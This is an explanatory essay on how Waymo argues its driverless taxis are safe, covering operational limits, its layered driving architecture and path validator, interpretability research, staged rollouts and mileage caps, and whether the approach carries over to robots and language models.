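# Waymo's safety strategy for self-driving cars, and whether it transfers to learned robots and language models

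## What Waymo operates and what it claims about safety

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. A passenger orders a car through a phone app, and the car drives itself through ordinary traffic to pick them up and take them to their destination. Waymo calls the sensors, computers and software that do the driving the Waymo Driver. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on large numbers of examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. Nobody can trace in detail why a large network produces the output it does. Waymo nonetheless argues that the cars are safe enough to carry the public, and it relies mostly on behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what the cars do in tests and on the road.

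### From a Google project to a taxi service

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a contest for driverless vehicles in a mock city on an abandoned air base. Dmitri Dolgov, later Waymo's co-chief executive, worked on it as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. In *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver* (2024), he told the investor David George that about a dozen people from the DARPA contests came together at Google in 2009 to continue developing driverless vehicles. Their project became Waymo in 2016.

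The hardware in 2007 was similar to today's, with cameras, radar and other sensors feeding a computer that tells the car what to do, but the software was different. In the early years, Dolgov said, AI meant decision trees and image features that engineers designed by hand. From about 2012, neural networks greatly improved object recognition. After 2017, the transformer, a newer type of neural network, let the team apply learning to predicting what other people on the road will do and to planning the car's own path. Learning spread through the system while Waymo was preparing to operate without a human in the driver's seat.

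Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, after publishing a description of how it manages safety. According to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, the service grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in spring 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that a spokesperson was still giving the figure as "over half a million" in November 2026. But weekly driverless mileage had meanwhile risen by about half, to 6 million, and FutureSearch's own guess is 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week.

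According to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, and the company had 15 more on its list and planned to launch in London and Tokyo. The fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles in November, based on a fleet-wide recall reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

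### The terms of the argument

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo operates at Level 4, where the system drives with no human ready to take over, but only within stated conditions. A passenger can sleep during the ride.

The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the makers designed the system to work. An ODD can shrink as well as grow. Until November 2026, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (the 13 areas and the 15 cities presumably cover much the same territory). Then the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the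 state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in the other states too. This in effect removed freeways from the ODD, while service continued on surface streets.

Rider-only miles are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the car. Despite the name, they include miles with no passenger, such as when a car drives to its next pickup, but exclude miles with a test specialist behind the wheel. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles in the latest California data carried no passenger. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Almost nine-tenths of them were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

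*Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's account of how it judges readiness, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition that the industry and its regulators also use. This definition allows for the risk that always remains after the makers have reduced the hazards they know of. Engineers call this the residual risk, and they ask whether it is acceptable. In Dolgov's example of a typical collision, somebody drives into the back of a Waymo that is standing at a red light. No software can remove that risk entirely, and few people would keep the cars off the road because of it. A car that ran one red light in a thousand would also carry a residual risk, but nobody would accept that one. The definition doesn't set the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and Waymo writes that the industry has reached no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

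A safety case is a document in which a company makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, Waymo began carrying the public in Denver in 2026. The top claim in a safety case for that service would be that driverless rides there pose no unreasonable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the cars can cope with snow over the lane markings, or stay parked when the snow is too deep, and test results would support each of those claims. This structure is useful because a critic can point to a particular claim and ask what evidence supports it. Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a release is ready, and these contribute to its larger safety case.

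### Safer than people, and safe enough

Waymo makes two separate claims about safety. The first is that its cars are "better than humans at avoiding crashes that result in injuries". By its figures, they have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The second is that before each major change to the software, the vehicle or the territory, the company has established that the residual risk is acceptably low.

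Neither claim implies the other. When California restricted the freeway driving, its regulators called it "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The 95% figure did not change. Both the finding and the figure can be right, because the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways. Even if they included freeways, an average over hundreds of millions of miles could be good while the cars were dangerous in some conditions. A car could also be acceptably safe in some narrow use without anyone having enough miles to show that it beats a human driver.

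Waymo says that it evaluates readiness through the safety case, and it describes its crash record as "retrospective validation". The headline percentages are therefore evidence about software and streets that Waymo had already judged fit for use, and it had to base that judgement on other evidence.

### What it could mean to understand a learned driver

Whether this amounts to safety without understanding depends on what one wants to understand. Suppose a police officer at a crash scene holds up a hand, and a car stops but then pulls away too soon. One of the recalls of November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An engineer who asks for an explanation could want any of three things.

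The most demanding explanation is an account of which of the network's millions of internal values stood for the raised hand, and how they combined with everything else to produce "go". Researchers call the attempt to give such accounts interpretability. Waymo's case for safety does not depend on having them. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company post of August 2026, Waymo says it is hard to understand how pure end-to-end models reach decisions. In these models, one network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. The post offers no method for interpreting the inside of such a network, and Waymo's remedy is instead to build the system differently.

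The engineer could locate the fault without knowing why either network did what it did, by checking the intermediate outputs the system reports between sensors and steering. These would show whether the system detected a person at that spot, whether it identified the person as a police officer with a hand up, and what path it then proposed. If the officer was missing from the outputs, the fault was in perception, and if the officer was there but the proposed path still went forward, the fault was in the decision.

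One of Waymo's ten lessons is that "You can't build trust with a black box." The company describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This requires the path to be in a form that another program can read. But the check can only accept or reject a path, not explain why the model proposed it. Waymo also describes the layer itself as "AI-based", so it is probably not a short list of rules that anyone could easily audit. Waymo therefore does reject the black box, but only in the sense that the system's parts exchange readable output and a second system can veto it.

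Or the engineer might set the mechanism aside and ask how often the cars pull away from an officer too soon, under what circumstances, and how serious the consequences tend to be. Insurers treat motorists in roughly this way. They can estimate fairly well how many claims ten thousand customers will make in a year, even though they can't predict what any one customer will do at a given junction. If a company can reliably make predictions like that about its fleet before release, it can bound the risk.

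Waymo's main claim is that it can make predictions of this sort. *Safe to Deploy* describes determining readiness "predictively, ahead of deployment", then using crash data to check the predictions. So "safety without understanding" is a fair description with respect to the networks' internal computation. It is too strong for the intermediate outputs, some of which Waymo can inspect and check. It misrepresents Waymo's position on behaviour, because the company claims to know how the cars will behave, at least on average and within the ODD. Whether Waymo knows this well enough is a separate question.

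### The argument in outline

Waymo's safety argument, pieced together from its publications, is roughly as follows. The cars drive only under stated conditions. Waymo has tested them heavily for those conditions, on closed courses, in simulation and against a model of an attentive human driver, and they have passed. On the road, an independent system checks each path the driving model proposes and can stop a dangerous one. Waymo gradually extends the service to more riders and places as evidence comes in. So far, the cars have had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. The remaining risk under those conditions is therefore acceptable, even though nobody can explain how the networks work internally.

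The five premises do not strictly prove the conclusion. All five could be true and the cars could still have a dangerous flaw in how they drive that had not yet appeared in testing or on the road. Waymo itself writes that no single metric or method is enough to decide the question, and Dolgov said in his conversation with George that the decision to deploy rests on all the methods taken together. Each premise is meant to make up for a weakness in another. Narrow conditions leave less for the tests to miss. If the tests still miss something, the independent check may catch it. If it doesn't, a gradual release means that fewer people are exposed when the problem appears. Waymo began airport rides in Las Vegas this way in 2026, first giving access to people who already rode with it in the city and planning to add others over time before opening to everyone.

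These premises are in some tension. The last of Waymo's ten lessons is that there is no substitute for driving without a human driver, because it brings up situations that simulation and supervised driving obscure. If that is right, testing before release is incomplete by the company's own account, and Waymo can learn some of what it needs to know only with passengers aboard and other people on the street. Gradual release reduces the risk of learning this way but cannot eliminate it, and the people who bear that risk include pedestrians who did not choose to use the service.

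### Why people ask whether it transfers

Waymo's taxis, learned robots and large language models all run on neural networks that nobody can explain. Companies are already putting learned robots to work, including humanoids, and the public uses language models to answer questions and write software. If companies couldn't deploy such systems until researchers could explain their internal computation, most would be delayed for a long time. Waymo seems to offer a way around this problem, because it uses large neural networks for driving, where mistakes can kill people, with no human supervisor in the vehicle, and has published a record of the results.

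Waymo's technology is also related to language models, so at least some of its safety strategy probably transfers to them. Waymo reports that its models benefit from the same scaling laws that drove progress in language models, meaning that they improve regularly with more data and computation. It also trained one part of its system with Gemini, Google's family of language models.

But the premises are about taxis, which have four advantages. A taxi operates in an area that can be marked on a map. It proposes a path that a second program can check before the car moves. Its failures are mostly collisions, which police and regulators already record, and millions of human drivers provide a crash rate for comparison. A humanoid robot in a home perhaps has some of these advantages, and a language model that accepts almost any request from a stranger may have fewer. Whether the strategy transfers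 depends on which advantages each system has and whether anything can replace the ones it lacks.

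## How the driving system is built and which parts can be inspected

Waymo's driving software describes the car's surroundings in a form that other programs can read. A second program needs this description to check the car's path before the car moves. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes the system's parts and how they connect, but gives no figures for how well each part works. The post appeared shortly after incidents in which Waymo's cars killed pets. Jones reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) that a spokesperson denied the post was a response to bad press and said the company wanted to explain to the AI community how its technology differs from its competitors'.

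### From the sensors to a proposed path

Waymo's early software chained many specialised programs, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that detected when a light turned green. Waymo found this impossible to maintain as the system grew, so it moved to a few large networks. It now derives its driving software from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three main components.

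One of Waymo's examples shows what each component contributes. A vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but there is a clear lane past it. The cameras capture colours and the text of signs. Lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar measures speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The first component, the sensor fusion encoder, combines these readings over time and outputs a description of the scene, including the objects in it. The software also uses a detailed stored map as an input. At this stage, the description might include only a stationary vehicle with a free lane beside it, which would not give the car a reason to turn back.

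The second component is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then tuned it on driving data, so it can draw on general knowledge, such as the danger of burning vehicles. It can use camera images to produce a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. But Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and too weak at spatial judgement to work alone. The encoder therefore handles whatever needs an immediate reaction, and the vision-language model supplies hints about what the scene means.

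Both feed the third component, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, along with signals that help validate those paths. A validation layer separate from the Foundation Model then accepts or rejects the paths.

### What passes between the components

The components exchange structured representations and learned embeddings. Structured representations describe objects, their attributes, and elements of the road layout, such as lanes, in a form people can read. An entry might in effect read "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left at 4 metres per second". Learned embeddings are long lists of numbers that one network produces and another uses. Nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number, and people usually can't work one out afterwards.

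Waymo keeps the embeddings because an object list leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to include. For example, a cyclist who glances over one shoulder is probably about to change lanes, and an embedding can represent that glance even if the object list only has fields for position and speed. Waymo keeps the structured representations to check paths while the car drives, run simulations efficiently, and score the driving during training and evaluation.

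The embeddings also let Waymo train the components together. During training, a program compares the system's output with the desired output, calculates how each internal value contributed to the error, and adjusts those values slightly. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. The corrections reach even the components that process sensor data, so these learn to produce whatever helps the car drive well. If the modules were trained separately, a correction for bad driving would reach only the module that chose the path. Waymo calls its training "end to end" in this sense, but its system still has readable intermediate outputs, which a pure end-to-end model would lack.

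The structured representations are good evidence of what the system detected, but they are not a complete record of what a decision depended on. They run alongside the embeddings rather than replacing them, so the World Decoder can use information that never appears in the object list. Suppose again that a car pulls away from a police officer too soon, and that the list correctly shows an officer with a raised hand. An engineer who concluded from the list that perception worked and the decision was wrong could be mistaken, because the embedding might have represented the gesture poorly and the decoder might have relied on the embedding.

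### Large teachers and small students

The models Waymo trains first are too big to run in a car. It therefore adapts the Foundation Model into large "teacher" models for driving, simulating traffic and criticising the driving, and distils each into a smaller "student". Distillation generally involves running the teacher on many examples and training the student to reproduce its outputs. Waymo says distillation produces better small models for a given amount of data and computation. The onboard student has the same overall structure as the Foundation Model.

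Driving researchers also use "teacher" for a model that learns to drive with access to the true positions of everything around it. In this method, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reviews, the student has to imitate the teacher from raw sensor data alone. Waymo's teachers, by contrast, differ from its students mainly in size. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) is closer to Waymo's practice. It trains a large vision-language model to reason about driving scenes, then compresses it into a model small enough to run in real time.

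The student's performance matters most for safety because the student drives the cars that carry the public. A student can match its teacher closely on average and still differ from it in rare scenes, because rare scenes contribute little to the average. The teacher's general knowledge is most useful in rare scenes such as those with burning vehicles. A good test result for the teacher is therefore weak evidence of how the car will perform unless the student passes the same test. Waymo's post does not report how much performance the students lose relative to their teachers.

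### Checking a path before the car follows it

Waymo describes the validation layer as "a hard backstop" against proposed paths that break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision.

Checking a path can be much easier than producing one. The driving model has to choose among countless possible paths, weighing progress, comfort and courtesy as well as safety, while a checker only has to accept or reject one. For instance, a car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* after a delay *t* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 22 metres. If the path would have the car still travelling at that speed 15 metres behind a stopped lorry, the checker can reject it from this calculation alone. It can also err on the side of caution, since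 a needless rejection usually causes only a delay, although a sudden stop on a freeway is dangerous too.

The calculation works only if the checker has the lorry's position. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says that the structured representations make the validation possible and that the World Decoder produces signals for it. So the layer seems to depend at least partly on the same perception as the driving model. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the driving model may propose a path through where the pedestrian is standing, and the checker may fail to reject it.

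How much this matters depends on how often the driving model and the checker fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the model proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in a hundred of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths occur because an object is missing from the description both rely on, the checker misses all of those and one in a hundred of the rest. A dangerous path then gets through slightly more than once in a million miles, about eleven times as often. Using three kinds of sensor makes a missing object less likely, because radar still works in fog that blocks a camera's view. But a single encoder combines the data from all three, and a fault there could affect everything downstream. Waymo has not said whether the checker also receives sensor data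 that bypasses the encoder.

The validation layer also can't reject a path for a reason that nobody has built or trained into it. A path past the burning vehicle might break no traffic law and hit no object, so the layer would quite possibly approve it if the vision-language model failed to produce its warning. Applying traffic laws can also require judgement, such as deciding whether a row of cones closes a lane. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, even though they presumably had the validation layer on board.

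Waymo says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so at least part of it is learned. This may help with the cones, because a learned checker can handle cases that are hard to write down as rules. But it also loses part of the benefit of having a checker. Anyone with the right measurements can verify a braking formula, whereas a learned judgement about whether a lane is closed needs evidence from tests, just as the driving model does. Outsiders cannot tell from Waymo's descriptions how much of the layer is learned.

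### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that pure end-to-end systems fall short of the company's "safety bar" when a fleet drives as much as Waymo's does. The article, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems. Thirumalai argued that even the best AI models sometimes hallucinate, or make confident errors. A chatbot user can ask again after such an error, but a car has already acted on it.

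Waymo's cars drive about 6 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, so one serious error per million miles would mean about six a week. An attentive driver might catch most of them. According to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla uses only cameras and trains its system on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. Those drivers have the job of catching errors, which Waymo gives to its validation layer.

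Waymo has researched the approach it rejects. *EMMA* (2024) describes a model that takes camera video, a route instruction and the car's recent movements, and predicts the path the car should follow. The paper lists three obstacles to using the model on the road: it could not combine camera images with lidar or radar, it needed a lot of computation, and testing it required expensive simulation of realistic sensor data. The paper does not list opacity as an obstacle, and the model could even write out a rationale before predicting a path, which improved its performance. Waymo's published reasons for not putting EMMA in its cars were therefore mostly practical, and its objection to black boxes is an additional argument.

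Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and its regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data, and would be harder for newer rivals to meet. One of those rivals, London-based Wayve, had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). In September, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put Wayve's system in its cars within two years, as Lambert reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026). Investors and carmakers evidently think Wayve's approach can work, but the funding and the deal are not evidence about crashes.

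Waabi, which develops driverless lorries and robotaxis, says end-to-end systems don't have to be opaque. It describes its own as "end-to-end trained" and "fully interpretable", and elsewhere as "a single, verifiable end-to-end AI model". In an earlier interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, its founder, Raquel Urtasun, dismissed "black box" driving systems as impossible to explain or verify. Waabi thus agrees with Waymo's objection but denies that it applies to its own system. Since Waymo also trains its components end to end, the two companies' approaches may be more alike than they sound. They would differ in how much of the decision passes through outputs that people can read, which can't be determined from the companies' slogans.

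A checker can work without a scene description from the learned driver. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) combines an end-to-end model that outputs paths with a separate physics-based controller. A company could go further and give the checker its own perception system. This would be expensive, but the checker might then share fewer errors with the driver than Waymo's does. The case for an independent check is therefore stronger than the case against end-to-end driving. Waymo has published no comparison of its design with a pure end-to-end system on the same roads, so its claim about the safety bar rests on its word and its considerable experience.

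### Explaining a planner from the inside

Researchers at MIT and Motional, another driverless-car company, tried to find out on a real car why a network chose one path over another, which is different from reading what passes between networks. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

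The original planner receives a list of objects and considers 146 candidate paths. For each path, it computes an embedding *z* that represents the path in its surroundings. A final layer, *R*, turns *z* into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. Because *z* is just a list of numbers, nobody could explain why one path outscored another.

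CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones. The first, *C*, turns *z* into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second, *R′*, scores the path using only those concept scores. The formula *R*(*z*) becomes *R′*(*C*(*z*)), and the rest of the network stays the same. The researchers trained the new layers both to label the concepts correctly and to choose the same paths as the original planner. Because *R′* receives no other information, the concept scores determine the choice of path. In Waymo's design, by contrast, information can also pass through embeddings that bypass the readable outputs.

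In simulation, the modified planner drove as well as the original, with differences of less than 1% on every measure. The concept labels were much less reliable. Precision averaged 23% across the concepts, so when CW-Net flagged a concept, it was wrong about three times out of four. It detected slow driving well but almost never recognised cyclists. The researchers argue that these failures are informative, because the planner probably never learned to distinguish a concept that the classifier can't find. But if a handful of often mislabelled scores can reproduce the planner's driving almost exactly, those scores probably carry more information than their names suggest. A display reading "approaching stopped vehicle" would then correctly identify which score mattered but describe only part of what that score measured.

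The team then tested CW-Net in a car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, and watched for unexpected behavior. In one place, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display indicated nearby parked vehicles, and when the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again. This test used a variant in which the concept scores are computed alongside the decision but do not determine it, so the explanation was less certain to be the real one. Elsewhere, the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. This ruled out the cone, but they could not explain why that stretch of empty track raised the score, because the layers that produce *z* were as opaque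 as before.

The third case bears most directly on Waymo's argument. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the researchers' planner was not configured to take cyclists as input. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time. Anyone watching only whether the car stopped would have missed the fault. An engineer could have found it without CW-Net by counting how often the emergency system intervened. The rate at which Waymo's validation layer rejects paths would therefore be very useful to outsiders, but the company does not report it in either of its posts.

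Three incidents on a track are a small sample, so the researchers also tested the explanations online. After watching replays of the incidents, 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public better understood why the car had acted as it did once they saw the concepts. In a further study, 100 people watched replays from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person had driven while CW-Net ran in the background. For surprising events, people who saw the concepts did better than those who saw only information about the car's motion, by about 1.0 standard deviation on why the car was acting as it did and 0.6 on what it would do if circumstances changed. For unsurprising events, the explanations made no significant difference.

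These results show that explanations from inside a planner can help people predict a car's behaviour, but the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", as Tomov (2026) acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. In simulations that began from a standstill, it avoided collisions only 81% of the time. The method also explains only the planning step, since it takes the object list as given. A robotaxi has no driver to read the display, but Kenny and colleagues suggest that engineers could use CW-Net to debug driverless cars. They also suggest that it could work in end-to-end systems, though they did not test this.

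### What the design lets engineers understand

Waymo's design mainly helps engineers locate faults, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only steering commands. However, the embeddings can sometimes lead an engineer to blame the wrong component. CW-Net lets engineers inspect more of the planner, but only through named concepts. Neither explains how the internal values of a large network combine to produce a decision, which a stricter standard of interpretability would require.

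Engineers also can't predict the car's behaviour just by inspecting these parts. A list of detected objects can show that the car missed a police officer on one occasion, but not how often it will miss one in the next million miles. Structured representations make such errors easier to count, because a program can compare thousands of lists with correctly labelled scenes. Waymo still has to measure the error rates by driving and simulating, and a rate measured on dry streets in Phoenix may not hold on snow in Denver.

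## Limiting where the car drives and widening the limits in steps

Waymo has little evidence about how its cars perform in conditions they have rarely driven in, so it excludes those conditions at first and adds them gradually. The operational design domain (ODD) sets the limits, and Waymo can widen it one condition or one city at a time.

### Writing down the limits

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) also includes time of day and traffic among the conditions that an ODD can restrict. In practice, an ODD is a list of such attributes with a permitted range for each. In October 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the state's first permit for testing with nobody at the wheel, which contained a short list of this kind. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the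 permit allowed driving by day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, and the cars could handle fog and light rain. StateScoop reported that it covered 40 cars around Mountain View and in some neighbouring towns.

A company can choose a narrower ODD than its permit allows. In November 2025, the DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area, which had covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. CBS News reported that Waymo had given no timetable for serving the added territory.

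The attributes also depend on one another. With the delay and braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 76 metres from 65. If fog cuts the distance at which the sensors reliably detect an obstacle to 50 metres, the car can still drive safely on a residential street, but on a freeway it would have to slow to about 50 miles per hour. For this reason, Waymo derives the sensor range it requires from the speeds in the ODD. A list that treated fog and speed separately would either exclude foggy residential streets where the car can drive safely or allow it to drive at 65 miles per hour on a foggy freeway, where it couldn't stop in time.

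### What the car does at the edge

The geographical limit is the easiest to enforce, because the software rejects any pickup point, destination or route outside the area. The boundary can also change at short notice. Sierra Daily News reports that new California rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter, and must leave if they are already inside.

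Weather is harder, because the car has to detect for itself that conditions have gone beyond the permitted range. When it does, a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the chance of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish the trip. Waymo's 2020 paper describes the choice of response as a comparison of the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. The paper gives the most detail on equipment faults. The car can drive itself to a side street and park after a partial fault, but if the main system fails completely, lower-level computers apply the brakes.

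Stopping isn't always safe. If a car stops in a freeway lane because of thick fog, other drivers can't see it until late. Waymo therefore sets target rates for improper stops, with particular attention to those near high-speed routes. The car needs to recognise worsening conditions early enough to reach an exit, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the car can detect that it is approaching the limit.

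### How freeways entered the ODD and left it again

For a new place or condition, Waymo starts by having people drive the cars, which also lets it build its detailed map. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel who can take over. Waymo removes the specialist only after that stage, and it usually carries its own employees before the public. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also mentions trials on closed courses.

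The supervised stage can be very long. By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven themselves over 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those miles, or about one in 270, were without a specialist. In early 2020, its Arizona service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5% to 10% of them were driverless.

Waymo took even longer to expand to freeways. The 2018 permit allowed driverless testing at 65 miles per hour, but Waymo didn't begin driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix until 2024. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. That was seven years after the permit, so Waymo's caution or the difficulty of the problem seems to have delayed the service more than the law did.

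Waymo decides separately whether it is ready for each significant step. The most detailed review comes before it removes the specialist, and covers whether the car can cope with equipment failures when nobody can take over. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's paper on how it approves releases, also describes separate reviews of whether the support operation is ready, with freeways as an example. But the paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can follow the order and timing of the steps but can't tell how good the cars had to be at each one.

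California also requires permits. A testing permit limits what a company can earn from the public, while a deployment permit allows it to charge for the service. Waymo first received a deployment permit in September 2021. A commercial passenger service also needs authorisation from the state's utilities commission (California DMV, 2021).

About half a year into the public freeway service, Waymo paused it nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It gradually resumed the rides from late July. Further incidents led to the DMV's ban on 11 November and the second nationwide pause. To return, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the agency has set no timetable. The cars still drive on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so Waymo has in effect gone back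 one stage.

### Four ways to limit a release

Within each stage, Waymo can further control how much risk it takes. Favarò and colleagues write that approving a release means deciding how it will go into service as well as whether it will. They describe four ways to control the risk.

Waymo chooses which new or changed attributes of the operational design domain (ODD) the release covers. If the evidence for driving in denser fog is weak, Waymo can approve the software but exclude those conditions. The cities in Waymo's published crash record have no significant snowfall, so its hundreds of millions of miles there provide little evidence for including snow.

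Waymo also releases new software to the fleet gradually, following a plan set in advance for each release. It monitors the cars more closely during the rollout, so it can check whether they perform as predicted while most of the fleet is still running the previous version.

Waymo can also cap the total miles its fleet drives, which limits exposure even if the release has an undiscovered flaw.

Finally, Waymo decides how many of the permitted miles to drive in each city. An ODD can set the same limit on rain intensity everywhere, but one city may get far more rain near that limit than another, or its rain may be less predictable. Waymo can drive fewer miles in a city until it knows more about conditions there.

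### What a cap on miles achieves

The expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo predicts one injury crash per million miles for a new release, but the true rate is four because testing missed a flaw. (Waymo's actual reported rate is 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers.)

| Miles allowed | Expected crashes if the rate is 1 | Expected crashes if the rate is 4 | Extra crashes |
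|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 million | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 million, about a week of driving for the whole fleet | 6 | 24 | 18 |

With a cap of 500,000 miles, the mistake causes 1.5 crashes on average, even if nobody notices it before the cars reach the cap. A larger mistake would cause more. If the true rate were 40 crashes per million miles, the same distance would bring 20 crashes on average. To choose a sensible cap, Waymo needs at least a rough idea of how wrong its prediction could be.

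A small cap also limits what Waymo can learn. If crashes are independent of one another, the flawed release has about a 14% chance of completing 500,000 miles without an injury crash. A rule to halt after two injury crashes would stop the flawed release 59% of the time and wrongly stop a good one 9% of the time. Over 2 million miles, a rule to halt after five injury crashes would do better, stopping the flawed release 90% of the time and the good one 5% of the time, but each halt would come only after five crashes that injured people.

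Serious injuries are too rare to use in this way. A release that had serious-injury crashes at the human rate of 0.21 per million miles would still have about a two-in-three chance of covering 2 million miles without one. Early in a rollout, Waymo must therefore look mostly at more frequent events, such as near misses and broken traffic rules, and assume that they are a good guide to serious injuries.

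Waymo can reduce the possible harm from a release without reducing total miles by driving fewer of those miles in a new city. Suppose the release has a well-established rate of 1 crash per million miles in one city, but its rate in a new city could be anywhere from 1 to 5. If Waymo splits 2 million miles equally between the two cities, the worst case is 6 expected crashes. If it drives only 200,000 of those miles in the new city, the worst case falls to 2.8, but Waymo takes longer to learn the new city's rate.

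Insurers face the same uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, including minor ones. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Jang had to estimate each city's mileage and probably set Austin's too low, since Waymo's total mileage there roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. The ranking also depends on which crashes are counted, because Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes in Waymo's own data.

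Jang then forecast crash rates for cities with no local record, based on their similarity to the four cities already measured. The 95% range for Miami ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The central forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver were all lower than the rate in any of those four, so they deserve little trust. The width of the ranges is more informative, because it reflects how hard it is to predict a fifth city's rate from only four. Waymo has far better data than Jang, but it also has no local driverless record when it starts in a new city.

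### Help from remote staff

Waymo says that its cars also contact a remote team when they meet something unexpected. The team can confirm what a car has detected and add context. If cones block part of a road, for instance, a remote assistant might tell the car which lane is open, or tell it to pull over and wait. Waymo writes that the staff cannot drive the car remotely and that the car doesn't need them for anything safety-critical or urgent.

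A remote driver would depend on the phone network, and at 65 miles per hour a car travels 29 metres during a one-second delay. If a remote assistant only gives advice, the car can wait for it. But if the assistant mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car may drive towards a work crew unless its own software rejects the advice.

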